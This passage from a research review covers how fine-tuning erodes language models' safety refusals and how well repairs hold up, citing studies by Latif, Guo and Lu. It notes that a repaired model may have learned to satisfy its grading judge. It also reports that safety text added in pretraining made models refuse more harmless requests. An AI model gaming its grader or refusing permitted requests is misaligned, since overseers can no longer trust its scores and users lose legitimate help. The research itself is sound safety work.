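The repaired model got one fewer math problem right, and its unsafe rate was close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The repair removed about a third of the unsafe responses, a far smaller share than repairs with plain refusals removed on ordinary chat models. Latif and colleagues leave a comparison with supervised fine-tuning to future work, so nobody knows whether ten plain refusals would have done better here. The method uses only 30 requests, but training generated 90,000 responses for the judge to grade.

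Latif and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They trained each version with one seed and had checked earlier trial runs on the same 200 test requests. The same judge, with nearly the same instructions, graded both the training and the test, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. They did not measure over-refusal because their only set of harmless requests overlaps with the training set.

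Latif and colleagues gave the model a safety prompt during training but not during the test. Lyu and colleagues advise the reverse, but the two results are compatible. Lyu and colleagues' math data never paired the prompt with a refusal, whereas Latif and colleagues used the prompt to elicit refusals they could reward, since rewards can't favor refusing over complying if the model always complies.

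### Does a repair survive the next fine-tune?

A repair probably won't survive further training if the next stage resembles the one that did the damage. A direct test would fine-tune a repaired model a second time. The closest evidence is from models that Guo and colleagues strengthened before any Alpaca training, which lost most of their refusals after 100 benign Alpaca examples. The gains vanished on other tests too, including StrongREJECT. On that test, about 10,000 safety examples raised the Llama model's share of safe answers from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the 100 Alpaca examples brought it back to 47.0%. A repair with ten examples is unlikely to offer more protection than those 10,000 did. Developers should therefore repair the model after the last stage of helpfulness training, and repeat the repair whenever training resumes.

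Lu and colleagues tried to make refusals more lasting by putting safety text at the very end of pretraining, which cut the loss of refusals during DPO by about a quarter in their small OLMo 2 models. The protection was larger in reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors, where the version with safety text lost 6.1 points and the one with ordinary web text lost 16.9, although both learned the task equally well. Protection during DPO depended heavily on the order of the text, with an average loss of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when a second block of web text followed it.

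The surviving effect was a general tendency to refuse. The version with safety text also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. The version with safety text also scored about 0.9 points lower on four general tests.

The larger obstacle is the amount of safety text needed. The protection was 9.1 points when the safety text equaled about 1% of the earlier pretraining. It was 3.0 points at 0.1%, though that estimate is uncertain, and about 0.5 points at 0.01%, the share for the finished OLMo 2 1B. Reaching 1% for that model would take 40 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues' collection has 219 million distinct tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it more than 180 times or find much more safety text.
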